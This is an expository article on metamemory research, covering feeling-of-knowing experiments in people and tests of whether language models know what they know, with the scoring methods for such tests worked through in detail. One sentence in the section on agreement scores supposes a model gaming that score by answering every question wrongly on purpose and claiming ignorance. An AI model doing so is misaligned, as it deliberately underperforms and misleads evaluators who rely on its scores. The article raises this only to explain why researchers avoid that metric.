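# Metamemory experiments as tests of what language models know they know

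## What metamemory experiments measure, and what a language model brings to them

Metamemory is a person's judgments about the contents and workings of their own memory, and how they use those judgments. Someone who cannot name the capital of Finland may still feel sure they could pick it from a list of cities. An experimenter can test this by giving them the list. If, across many questions, the person picks correctly more often when they felt sure than when they did not, they had some information about memories they could not recall.

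Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since at least 1965, when Hart tested whether people could recognize answers that they had failed to recall. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The work has a practical motive, because a system with good information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong could look those answers up or pass the question on, instead of stating errors in the same tone as facts. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these models, dates the growth of the work from 2023. It finds no agreement on what "metacognition", the wider term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, means for a model.

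In a metamemory experiment, the experimenter gives the subject an item, such as a question or a pair of words to learn. The subject tries to recall the answer, or studies the item, and then makes a judgment about it. The subject then takes a memory test, called the criterion test, and the experimenter computes a score relating the judgments to the test results. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, point out that a general-knowledge question is a word pair that the person learned before coming to the laboratory, with "What is the capital of Finland?" as the prompt and "Helsinki" as the response. Experimenters use such questions when they care only about retrieval, and teach people new pairs when they also need to control the learning.

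Metamemory experiments need a criterion test because people's judgments can be consistent without being accurate. In Nelson and Narens's first experiment, in 1976, people studied number-word pairs once and then judged which ones they were more likely to recognize later. They gave nearly the same judgments when asked again, but those judgments hardly predicted recognition. Nelson and Narens compared their subjects' metamemory to a fun-house mirror, which shows a stable but distorted image. They eventually concluded that the pairs had not been stored in long-term memory well enough for people to monitor them. Similarly, if a model reports 80 percent confidence every time someone repeats a question, that shows only that its reports are consistent.

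The two main scores are sensitivity and calibration. Sensitivity is how well the judgments separate items the subject will get right from items the subject will get wrong. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed rates of success. Someone who says "60 percent" to every question, and gets 60 percent of them right, has perfect calibration and no sensitivity.

### When each judgment comes

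| Judgment | When the subject makes it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment of learning (JOL) | During or after study, before the test | Whether the subject will remember the item on a later test |
| Answerability judgment | After reading the question, before answering | Whether the subject can answer correctly |
| Feeling of knowing (FOK) | After trying and failing to recall the answer | Whether the subject will recognize the answer |
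| Retrospective confidence | After answering | Nothing still to come; it concerns whether the answer already given is correct |
| Declining a test | When the experimenter offers a way out of answering | Success or failure on the test, which the experimenter infers from the choice |

Nelson and Narens reported that judgments of learning and feeling-of-knowing judgments correlate only weakly with each other, and suspected that they draw on different aspects of memory. A good result on one kind of judgment is therefore poor evidence about another.

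Authors also use these names differently. People can often say whether they could answer a question faster than they can answer it, as quiz show contestants do when they press the buzzer, and Nelson and Narens called this a preliminary feeling of knowing. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "functional feeling of knowing" for a model's reply when asked whether it can answer correctly. In the table, that is an answerability judgment, since no recall has failed. FOK here always means the judgment made after recall fails.

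### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens divide a system that regulates its own memory into two levels. The object level learns and remembers, and the meta level contains a model that simulates the current state of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an activity. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control gives the meta level no information about the object level, so monitoring is also needed. The object level has no model of the meta level.

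A student preparing for an exam monitors learning by judging whether they have learned a word pair, and controls it by moving on to the next pair. If the judgment is wrong, so is the decision based on it. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, the instructions told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled 49 percent. Monitoring also affects how people search memory, since they search longer for an answer before giving up when their feeling of knowing (FOK) is stronger.

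Nelson and Narens treated what people say about their own minds as data to be explained. They proposed to study introspection the way a student of optics studies a telescope, to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts, rather than assume it was accurate, as an early astronomer did with the view through a telescope.

That attitude carries over to models, but it limits what the tests can show. The score depends only on the judgments and the test results, so a system could score well without any inner experience, and a person with vivid feelings of knowing could score at chance. None of these tests, then, settles whether a model has feelings. Fu and colleagues disclaim any implication of subjective experience. Liu and colleagues describe a dispute in which some researchers hold that models merely reproduce patterns of self-description from their training text, while others report functional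 access to internal states. Experiments can make progress on functional access because it has consequences that a test can detect.

Nelson and Narens define the levels by the direction in which information flows, so the framework does not require a model to have a separate component for self-knowledge. The question is whether information about the model's stored knowledge reaches its judgments, and whether those judgments change what it does. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that people form a second representation that evaluates the first, and that models may not do so unless a prompt asks for it.

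### Where a language model's answers come from

A model's knowledge sits in two places. During pretraining, developers adjust billions of numbers, the model's weights, until it predicts text well, and many facts end up in those weights as a side effect. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this parametric memory. The other place is the context window, the text that the model can draw on while responding, including the response so far. In 2026 the largest Claude models accept up to a million tokens of it, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. (A token is a word or piece of a word, for Claude about 3.5 characters of English.)

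Metamemory experiments need to distinguish closed-book questions from open-book ones. A model asked for the capital of Finland must rely on its weights if nothing else is in its context window, but it can copy the answer if the window also contains an encyclopedia article on Finland. Commercial products can add search results or notes from earlier conversations to the window before the user's first message, so an experimenter who wants to test parametric memory has to keep these out.

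A model starts each fresh conversation from the same weights, so an experimenter can ask for the answer in one conversation and for a judgment of whether the model knows it in another, with neither able to influence the other. Psychologists can't do this with people, because a person who has tried a question can't return to the state they were in before trying it. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used separate conversations for their tests in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*.

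**Tokens, probabilities and sampling.** At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. A model may therefore answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so testing whether it knows the answer means measuring how often it answers correctly. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but Anthropic's *Glossary* notes that identical inputs can still produce different outputs.

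The probabilities offer a second way to measure confidence. One can ask a model to state how sure it is, or one can read off the probability of the relevant token. Fu and colleagues, for example, take the probability of "yes" in reply to an answerability question and divide it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no":

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has probability 0.2, J is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, whichever word the model produces. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence computed from token probabilities usually has better sensitivity than confidence stated in words. A poor verbal report is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

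**Reasoning before an answer.** Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, which can help them recall facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes facts that models have stored but fail to produce without reasoning, and compares them to a word on the tip of the tongue. Reasoning also changes a model's judgment of whether it can answer. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, work through mathematics problems and asked it at successive points whether it could solve them. As the working grew longer, J moved toward 0 or 1. Their measure tracked agreement with the model's own final verdict, so it shows that the judgments became firmer but not whether they became more accurate. Once the reasoning contains a candidate answer, a question worded as an answerability judgment also becomes a test of retrospective confidence.

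**Fine-tuning.** After pretraining, developers train a model further on selected data. In one common method, people rank sample answers and training favors the kind they prefer. Such training can change what a model knows without updating its self-judgments to match. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from 2024, six from the Qwen2.5 family and one Llama 3.1, on factual questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, but sensitivity fell in six. They measured sensitivity by the AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher J than one it gets wrong. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy rose from 39 to 51 percent while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Further training on the judgments themselves raised sensitivity in all seven above its original level. A metamemory result therefore applies only to the version of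 the model tested, because an update can undo it.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the numbers a model's layers produce as it processes text. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted, before the model began writing a program, whether the program would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone, so some of the apparent foresight in such studies may come from crude features of the question.

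### Right, informed, and guided by the information

Three claims about a model are easy to confuse: that it is often right, that its outputs carry information about when it is right, and that it uses this information.

A model can seem to have self-knowledge just because it is accurate. If it answers 90 percent of questions correctly and always says it knows the answer, its self-reports match its performance 90 percent of the time, even though they don't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Park and colleagues found something close to this in Gemini 3 Flash, which answered 92.7 percent of trivia questions correctly and claimed to know 96.3 percent. Its claims matched its results on 90.7 percent of items, lower than the 92.7 percent it would have matched by saying "yes" every time.

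Park and colleagues measured item-by-item information, which is what metaknowledge means here, using d′, a measure of sensitivity that is zero at chance and that they call moderate at about 1. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. GPT 5.2 was less accurate than Gemini, at 85.2 percent, but had a higher d′ of 0.94. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the three, at 93.2 percent, and had a d′ of 0.95. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the results still show that one cannot infer sensitivity from accuracy. Even a good d′ does not show whether the information concerns the model's own memory or only which questions are hard for everyone.

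Showing that a model uses information is harder than showing that the information is present. A successful probe shows that a researcher with an answer key can extract the information; whether the model uses it "is a separate question", as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) puts it. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which the information was present but the model's behavior did not follow it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies the distinction between monitoring and control to AI agents, so it measures what an agent reports separately from what it does.

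The most direct evidence that language models use their confidence comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each chosen answer as a measure of confidence. Then they asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of them, and its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than question difficulty did.

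That is still a correlation, so they intervened on Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could alter. They calculated the difference between its average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model responded to new questions. The model abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when pushed hardest toward low confidence and on 7.0 percent when pushed hardest toward high confidence.

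This is good evidence that something in the model's activity drives the choice, though it is a little less clear that it is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted their questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the direction they added may contain part of the decision to abstain. In their statistical breakdown, shifted confidence accounts for 67 percent of the effect, but their measure of confidence also includes the probability of the abstain option. A cleaner test would build the direction from questions with no option to abstain, then check whether adding it still changed the choice when that option was available.

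## How to score a judgment about one's own knowledge

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and are asked, in separate conversations, whether they know the answer to each one. Model A answers 900 correctly. It responds "I know" for 864 of those and for 90 of the 100 it gets wrong. Model B answers 600 correctly. It responds "I know" for 450 of those and for 120 of the 400 it gets wrong.

The simplest score is agreement, the share of questions on which the judgment matches the result. Model A's judgments match on 864 questions it got right and 10 it got wrong, or 87.4 percent. Model B's match on 450 and 280, or 73 percent. A's agreement is much higher, but it would have been 90 percent if every judgment had been "I know", so its 46 replies of "I don't know" lowered its score by 2.6 points. B would have scored only 60 percent that way, so its judgments raised its score by 13 points.

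### Hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′

Psychologists usually handle this problem with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Answering the question is the type-1 task, and judging one's own answer is the type-2 task. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from a table of four type-2 counts:

| | Says "I know" | Says "I don't know" |
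|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | Hit | Miss |
| Answer wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two proportions summarize it:

H = hits / all correct answers

F = false alarms / all wrong answers

Model A has a hit rate H of 0.96 and a false-alarm rate F of 0.90, so it says "I know" almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Model B has rates of 0.75 and 0.30. Type-2 d′ turns each pair into one number:

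d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell) curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. This gives a d′ of about 0.47 for A (1.75 − 1.28) and about 1.20 for B (0.67 + 0.52).

The formula assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence that the model knows the answer, and that the model outputs "I know" when the evidence passes a threshold. It also assumes that the amounts of evidence form two bell curves with the same spread, one for questions the model answers correctly and one for questions it answers wrongly. d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F but does not change d′.

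If a model answers "I know" to every question it gets wrong, F is 1 and z(F) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a count to each cell of the table, which gives a finite but rather arbitrary value. Even when F is slightly below 1, a few answers can change d′ a lot. If Model A had answered "I know" for 95 of the questions it got wrong instead of 90, its d′ would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.11. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.47 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, because F depends on only 100 questions.

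### The same pattern in commercial models

Model A resembles the commercial models that Park and colleagues tested. They used what they call a dual-question protocol, in which each model answered a trivia question in one conversation and replied to "Do you know the answer to the following question?" in another. The hit and false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Model | Agreement | Agreement from always saying "yes" | H | F | d′ |
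|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.71% | 92.68% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 84.66% | 85.24% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.87% | 93.19% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Gemini has the highest agreement and the lowest d′. All three models would have had higher agreement if they had always said "yes", and Claude, which has the highest d′, would have gained the most. A model that is right 93 percent of the time will often be right even when it has doubts. Claude correctly answered 82 percent of the questions it said it did not know, and each of those correct answers counts as a failure when agreement is scored.

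Agreement is also a poor target for training. A model could score perfectly by deliberately answering every question wrongly and saying each time that it did not know. Park and colleagues therefore trained small open models with a reward that gave one point for a correct answer and one point for agreement, meaning "yes" with a correct answer or "no" with a wrong one. Their method makes many copies of a model with slightly altered weights, scores each copy, and shifts the original toward the copies that did best. Qwen2.5-3B's d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, above all three commercial models, although it still answered only 51 percent of the questions correctly. They also found a gain on invented facts that a model had just learned.

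### Gamma, AUROC and the problem of ties

Most psychologists who study metamemory have used a different score, the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. It needs no bell curves. Take every possible pair made of one question the model got right and one it got wrong. The pair is concordant if the model gave the higher judgment to the question it got right, and discordant if it gave the higher judgment to the other. With C concordant pairs and D discordant ones,

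gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Model A has 864 × 10 = 8,640 concordant pairs and 36 × 90 = 3,240 discordant pairs, so its gamma is about 0.45. Model B has 126,000 concordant pairs and 18,000 discordant pairs, so its gamma is 0.75.

Gamma ignores ties, the pairs in which both questions received the same judgment. When the only judgments are "yes" and "no", many pairs are ties. Model A has 90,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and 78,120 of them are ties, so its gamma is calculated from the remaining 13 percent. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show how ignoring ties inflates the score. They take one imaginary person's judgments of learning for 50 word pairs and sort the same data into ten, five and then two bins. Gamma rises from 0.904 to 0.915 to 0.932. They attribute gamma's popularity largely to a 1984 article by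 Nelson, who recommended it partly because it assumes only that the judgments have an order.

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, counts a tie as half a success. To draw the curve from ratings on a five-point scale, one first treats only the 5s as "I know" and computes H and F, then does the same with the 4s and 5s together, and so on down the scale. Each step gives a point, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. Straight lines join the points, starting from (0, 0), and the area under them is

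AUROC = ½ Σ (Hₖ₊₁ + Hₖ)(Fₖ₊₁ − Fₖ)

where k numbers the points from left to right. Plain "yes" and "no" judgments give just one point between the corners, and the area reduces to (1 + H − F)/2, which is 0.53 for Model A and 0.725 for Model B.

Gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when there are no ties, but the two values can differ widely when there are many. For Model A, this formula gives a gamma of 0.06, while counting pairs gives 0.45. If the two bell curves assumed by d′ were correct, the true gamma would be about 0.26, and both estimates would be far off. In Higham and Higham's simulations, counting pairs tended to overestimate gamma, while applying the formula to an AUROC measured with straight lines between the ROC points tended to underestimate it. The straight-line method was closer in 31 of 36 conditions, and both methods generally became more accurate as the rating scale gained points.

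With a language model, an experimenter can often avoid ties by reading the probability of "yes" instead of only the word. Park and colleagues did this for three Qwen2.5 models and found the same improvement from training that d′ had shown, with AUROCs of about 0.75 afterward. Percentages that a model states in words help less because they cluster at a few round numbers. For human subjects, some researchers report two scores. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, an eye-tracking study of feelings of knowing, reports gamma, for continuity with older work, and d_a, a relative of d′ that allows the two curves to have different spreads.

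### Are the two spreads equal?

Fleming and Lau advise against type-2 d′ because it assumes that the evidence for correct and incorrect answers follows two bell curves of equal spread. This is mathematically impossible if the evidence in the type-1 task follows two such curves. The score then shifts with a subject's readiness to say "yes", which it was supposed to factor out.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) checked the assumption on four open models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion weights each: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and two versions of Llama 3 8B, before and after training to follow instructions. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers across the four models. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, without asking the models to judge anything.

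Plotting z(H) against z(F) at many thresholds tests the assumptions behind d′. If confidence follows a bell curve for correct answers and another for wrong ones, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the spread for wrong answers divided by the spread for correct ones. The lines were very nearly straight, which supports the assumption of bell curves. But on the TriviaQA questions the slopes ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 1.18 for the untuned Llama, whereas d′ requires a slope of 1. The models kept the same order on a second set of questions, Natural Questions, but their slopes changed, with Gemma's rising from 1.01 to 1.18.

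With a slope of 0.78, d′ depends substantially on the threshold. Suppose a model with Mistral's line answered "yes" or "no". Its d′ would be 0.99 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rate of 53 percent, but 0.74 at Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 88 percent. The change in threshold alone would produce nearly the whole gap between Claude and Gemini in Park and colleagues' results. With the untuned Llama's line, d′ would instead rise from 1.62 to 1.83. Without graded judgments from Gemini, we can't tell which case applies to it, so its last place is less certain than it appears from the d′ values. The finding that high agreement can accompany weak sensitivity still holds, because it depends only on H and F.

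Cacioli's paper also shows how much these scores depend on marking the answers correctly. Its first two versions reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. The July 2026 revision withdraws this claim because the automatic marker had failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the marker had missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's. After a partial repair, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. Every formula in this section assumes the marks are correct, so a marker that misses more correct answers from wordy models can make models appear to differ in self-knowledge when they don't.

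### Calibration error

Calibration needs a score of its own, usually the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and accuracy_b and confidence_b are averages within the bin. Zero is perfect. The score needs probabilities, so it cannot handle a bare "I know", and the result can change with the choice of bins.

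More seriously, calibration error ignores sensitivity, so it can favor the less useful of two models. In Cacioli's example, one model gives 90 percent confidence for every answer and is right 90 percent of the time. The other is right 80 percent of the time, and gives 95 percent confidence whenever it is right and 60 percent whenever it is wrong. The first has an ECE of zero and the second has an ECE of 0.16, although anyone who noticed the second model's pattern could identify all its errors. The first model's score also depends on the difficulty of the test. If it gave the same confidence on a harder test and got 60 percent right, its ECE would be 0.30.

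The Brier score covers both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau split it into three parts:

Brier score = c̄(1 − c̄) + calibration − resolution

Here c̄ is overall accuracy. Calibration is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, and resolution is the variance of accuracy across those levels. The first model scores 0.09 + 0 − 0 = 0.09. The second scores 0.16 + 0.074 − 0.16 = 0.074, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. But the first term depends on accuracy alone, so a difference in total Brier score need not reflect a difference in self-knowledge.

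### Easy tasks flatter every raw score

Accuracy also affects the measures of sensitivity. In the extreme case, someone who guesses at random between two options gets half the answers right by luck, so nothing in that person's mind could distinguish the right ones. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 scores on existing data from people doing two-choice tasks. Gamma and AUROC rose by two to three standard deviations as the task became easier, although the people had presumably not become better at judging themselves within the experiment.

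Multiple-choice tests also distort scores, because a lucky guess counts as a miss even when the person rightly said they didn't know the answer. Two people might each take a 100-question test with four options per question and say "I know" for exactly the answers they know. One knows 80 answers and guesses 5 more correctly. The other knows 20 and guesses 20 more correctly. Their hit rates are 80/85 and 20/40, and their AUROCs are 0.97 and 0.75, although both judged their own knowledge perfectly. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, found that better performers had better sensitivity on multiple-choice tests but not on free-response ones, and attributed the difference to guessing. This affects any design that compares recall with recognition, because only the recognition test offers options to guess from.

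### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

Psychologists developed meta-d′ to correct for performance. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The type-1 d′ measures skill at the task itself. Its formula is the same as before, but H is now the proportion of positive sentences that the subject calls positive, and F is the proportion of negative sentences that the subject calls positive.

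Now imagine an ideal observer, who bases confidence on exactly the evidence used for the answer and loses none of it. For such an observer, the type-1 d′ and the threshold between the two answers fix the whole type-2 curve. One can therefore work backward from a real subject's confidence ratings and find the type-1 d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. That value is meta-d′. Since it has the same units as d′, the two can form a ratio:

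M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means that they reflect only 70 percent of it. In Rahnev's data the ratio barely changed with difficulty, falling by 0.18 standard deviations as the task became easier. But when d′ is close to zero, a small error in d′ causes a large error in the ratio. The ratio also rises somewhat when people use the upper end of the confidence scale more, and individual people's ratios were unstable from one day to the next.

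Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured meta-d′ in three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model did 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the other two. The researchers fitted meta-d′ to the confidence ratings with Fleming's program *HMeta-d* (2017).

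The ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' confidence reflected much, but not all, of the available evidence. GPT-5's ratio was steady across the tasks, at 0.86, 0.87 and 0.83, while its AUROC varied from 0.87 to 0.73 to 0.77. The differences in AUROC mostly reflect how easy each task was for GPT-5, rather than how well it could judge its own knowledge. In one comparison, the two scores gave opposite rankings. DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences had a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

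The same paper measures control as well as monitoring. Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong, and computed the type-1 threshold from the answers:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An unbiased subject has a threshold, c, of 0. GPT-5 shifted its threshold to avoid whichever answer was risky, and its c ranged from below −0.6 to above 0.6 on every task. The other two models usually shifted in the right direction too, but by less. This test needs no confidence ratings, so a model that reports its confidence badly could still do well on it.

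### Does meta-d′ carry over to free recall?

A model asked for the capital of Finland can produce any string of words rather than choosing between two categories, and there is no second kind of question to supply a type-1 false-alarm rate. Servajean and Servajean note that one can use "correct" and "incorrect" answers as the two categories, but warn that the assumptions may then fail. Cacioli used this method in the paper's first version but has since abandoned it. After relabeling, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, which forces their ratio close to 1. The remaining variation among the four models closely followed the slopes of their lines (rank correlation 0.95), so the ratio reflected unequal spreads rather than lost evidence. Park and colleagues also rejected meta-d′ for open questions. The objection seems decisive, because the ratio has no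 meaningful denominator.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, avoid the problem by giving models two-choice questions and fitting a measure closely related to meta-d′. This is sound, but it changes the memory test to one of recognition. A model choosing between Helsinki and Oslo, for example, will be right half the time by guessing.

For free recall, Cacioli uses an information-theoretic measure from Dayan. It divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness, and it doesn't require bell curves or a two-way choice. Model A's judgments remove about 1 percent of the uncertainty about which of its answers are right, and Model B's remove 15 percent. On TriviaQA, Cacioli's four models ranged from 15 percent for Gemma to 30 percent for the untuned Llama. When Cacioli kept only the most confident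 half of each model's answers, accuracy rose from 62.7 to 80.1 percent for Gemma and from 47.8 to 74.0 percent for the Llama.

This measure does not replace the M-ratio, because it divides by the uncertainty in the results, not by the evidence the model had. It therefore cannot show how much of that evidence went unused. It also ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both question sets.

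No score yet adjusts for accuracy in free recall the way the M-ratio does in two-choice tasks, so experimenters have to control for accuracy in the design. They can choose questions for each model so that all the models are about equally accurate and then compare their AUROCs, but the models then answer different questions. The test also needs enough wrong answers. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, but a model that answers 93 percent of questions correctly would have to answer about 1,400 to give 100 wrong answers.

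## Feeling of knowing in people

The usual way of studying the feeling of knowing (FOK) goes back to Hart's *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965), which reports two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) describes the procedure.

In Hart's two experiments, people first tried to answer general-information questions, such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" For each question they failed, they predicted whether they would recognize the correct answer. They then took a multiple-choice test on those questions, where the options for the planet question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart concluded that the feeling of knowing is a fairly accurate sign of what is in memory.

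The second test has to be more sensitive than the first, because a recall test scores all failures alike, even though a person may have no idea about one answer and nearly remember another. A recognition test can distinguish these cases, but it adds noise from lucky guesses and other sources. Someone may pick Jupiter as the largest planet because they know the other three options are small, without ever having learned that Jupiter is the largest. The wrong options may also be more plausible for some questions than for others. FOK judgments don't predict these effects, so a multiple-choice test makes the judgments look less accurate than they are.

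Nelson and colleagues had 32 students answer questions until each had missed 21, then rank the missed questions by how likely they were to recognize the answers. The students took a four-option test on nine of these questions, and the average gamma between ranking and recognition was 0.29. Another nine were tested without options. A projector flashed the correct answer for a few hundredths of a second, then for slightly longer each time, until the student could read it. Students tended to need fewer flashes for answers they had ranked higher, though the relation was weak (gamma −0.16). The feeling of knowing therefore has some connection to memory that guessing among options can't explain.

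### Why only the failed questions count

Most experimenters ask people to predict recognition only for answers they failed to recall, because asking about an answer just given correctly seems pointless. This leaves out the easiest cases. In a set of experiments described below, people who had recalled an answer correctly later recognized it 98.9 percent of the time, and they nearly always expected to. Excluding those items narrows the range of both the judgments and the test results, which usually lowers the correlation between them. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, asked for a judgment on every question and found an average gamma of 0.49, compared with 0.39 for only the questions that people had left blank.

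The questions that remain also differ from person to person. Someone who answers 90 percent of a quiz judges only its hardest tenth, while someone who answers 20 percent judges most of it. Comparing their gammas therefore confounds how well they judge with how hard their remaining questions were.

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, raised the further objection that asking for a judgment only after a missed question tells people they missed it. Suppose the question is the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain. If the person says "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If the person says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how likely they are to recognize the right answer, which reveals that "Liechtenstein" was wrong. The person may have been just as sure of it as someone else was of "Andorra". Nelson and colleagues dealt with this by telling students openly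 that they had missed every question they were about to judge. Koriat instead asked for a judgment every time and analyzed the blanks separately. Psychologists call a blank an omission error and a wrong answer a commission error, and people feel very differently about the two.

### General knowledge and newly studied material

In 1980, Nelson and Narens published norms showing how well people typically do on each of a set of general-knowledge questions. Experimenters can use these norms to choose questions of known difficulty and compare results between laboratories. Nelson and colleagues drew 145 of their questions from this collection.

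In *Feeling of Knowing in Episodic Memory*, Schacter (1983) instead used newly studied material and varied how people studied it and how he tested them. People were again only modestly accurate at predicting which items they would recognize, making many errors in both directions.

When people study new material, the experimenter knows everything they could have learned from it. If the item was a string of four letters, the experimenter can count how many letters a person recalls and how many of those are right. But people rarely recall more wrong information than right information from a recent study session. They sometimes do when answering general knowledge questions, because a whole population can share a mistaken belief, and Koriat's 1995 experiments depended on that.

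### On the tip of the tongue

The most familiar form of the feeling is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. In 1966, Brown and McNeill produced several hundred such states by reading students the definitions of rare English words, such as "sextant", and asking for the word. Students who felt they were about to find it guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down words that sounded like it. Their guesses were right more often than chance, and more accurate the closer they were to finding the word, which suggests that people who can't recall a word often still remember parts of it.

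Some definitions put people in a tip-of-the-tongue state much more often than others. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 62 definitions to 56 people, sorted each response into one of nine memory states, and found that these differences were consistent. The definitions also varied separately in how well they brought out the right word and how strong an initial feeling of knowing they produced. A definition could therefore make people feel they knew the word without helping them find it. Redundant definitions tended to do this, as did definitions that roughly fit several other words.

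Koriat (1998) observed that the real mystery is why feelings of knowing have any connection to what people know. Psychologists have offered three main explanations: direct access to the stored memory, the familiarity of the question, and the amount that comes to mind while a person searches for the answer.

### Direct access

Hart thought that memory includes a monitor that can detect whether an answer is in storage even when retrieval fails. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned or relearning things they already know. Koriat compares it to the directory of a computer disk, which lets a user check whether a file exists without opening it.

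This account explains why the feeling is accurate, and researchers long took that accuracy as evidence for it. Yaniv and Meyer found more specific support in 1987. They gave people definitions of rare words, then had them decide as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were real words. People did better on the words they had failed to produce but felt they knew. Perhaps the search had left those words slightly active in memory, too weakly for recall but strongly enough for the monitor to detect.

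Connor, Balota and Neely (1992), in *On the Relation Between Feeling of Knowing and Lexical Decision*, replicated the result and found the same pattern when people made the word decisions a week before they saw the definitions. Searching for a word can't activate it a week before the search starts, so something else must link the two tasks. Connor and colleagues proposed familiarity with the topic. Someone who knows about sailing will quickly recognize "sextant" as a word, and will also feel that they should know the name of a navigator's instrument.

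### Cue familiarity

Reder proposed in 1987 that people expect to know an answer when the question's terms feel familiar, without judging the answer itself. Researchers can test this by making the terms more familiar without teaching the answer. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reviews the experiments. Reder had people judge the frequency of single words, some of which later appeared in quiz questions. People then more often said at first glance that they could answer those questions, but they did not recall or recognize more of the answers.

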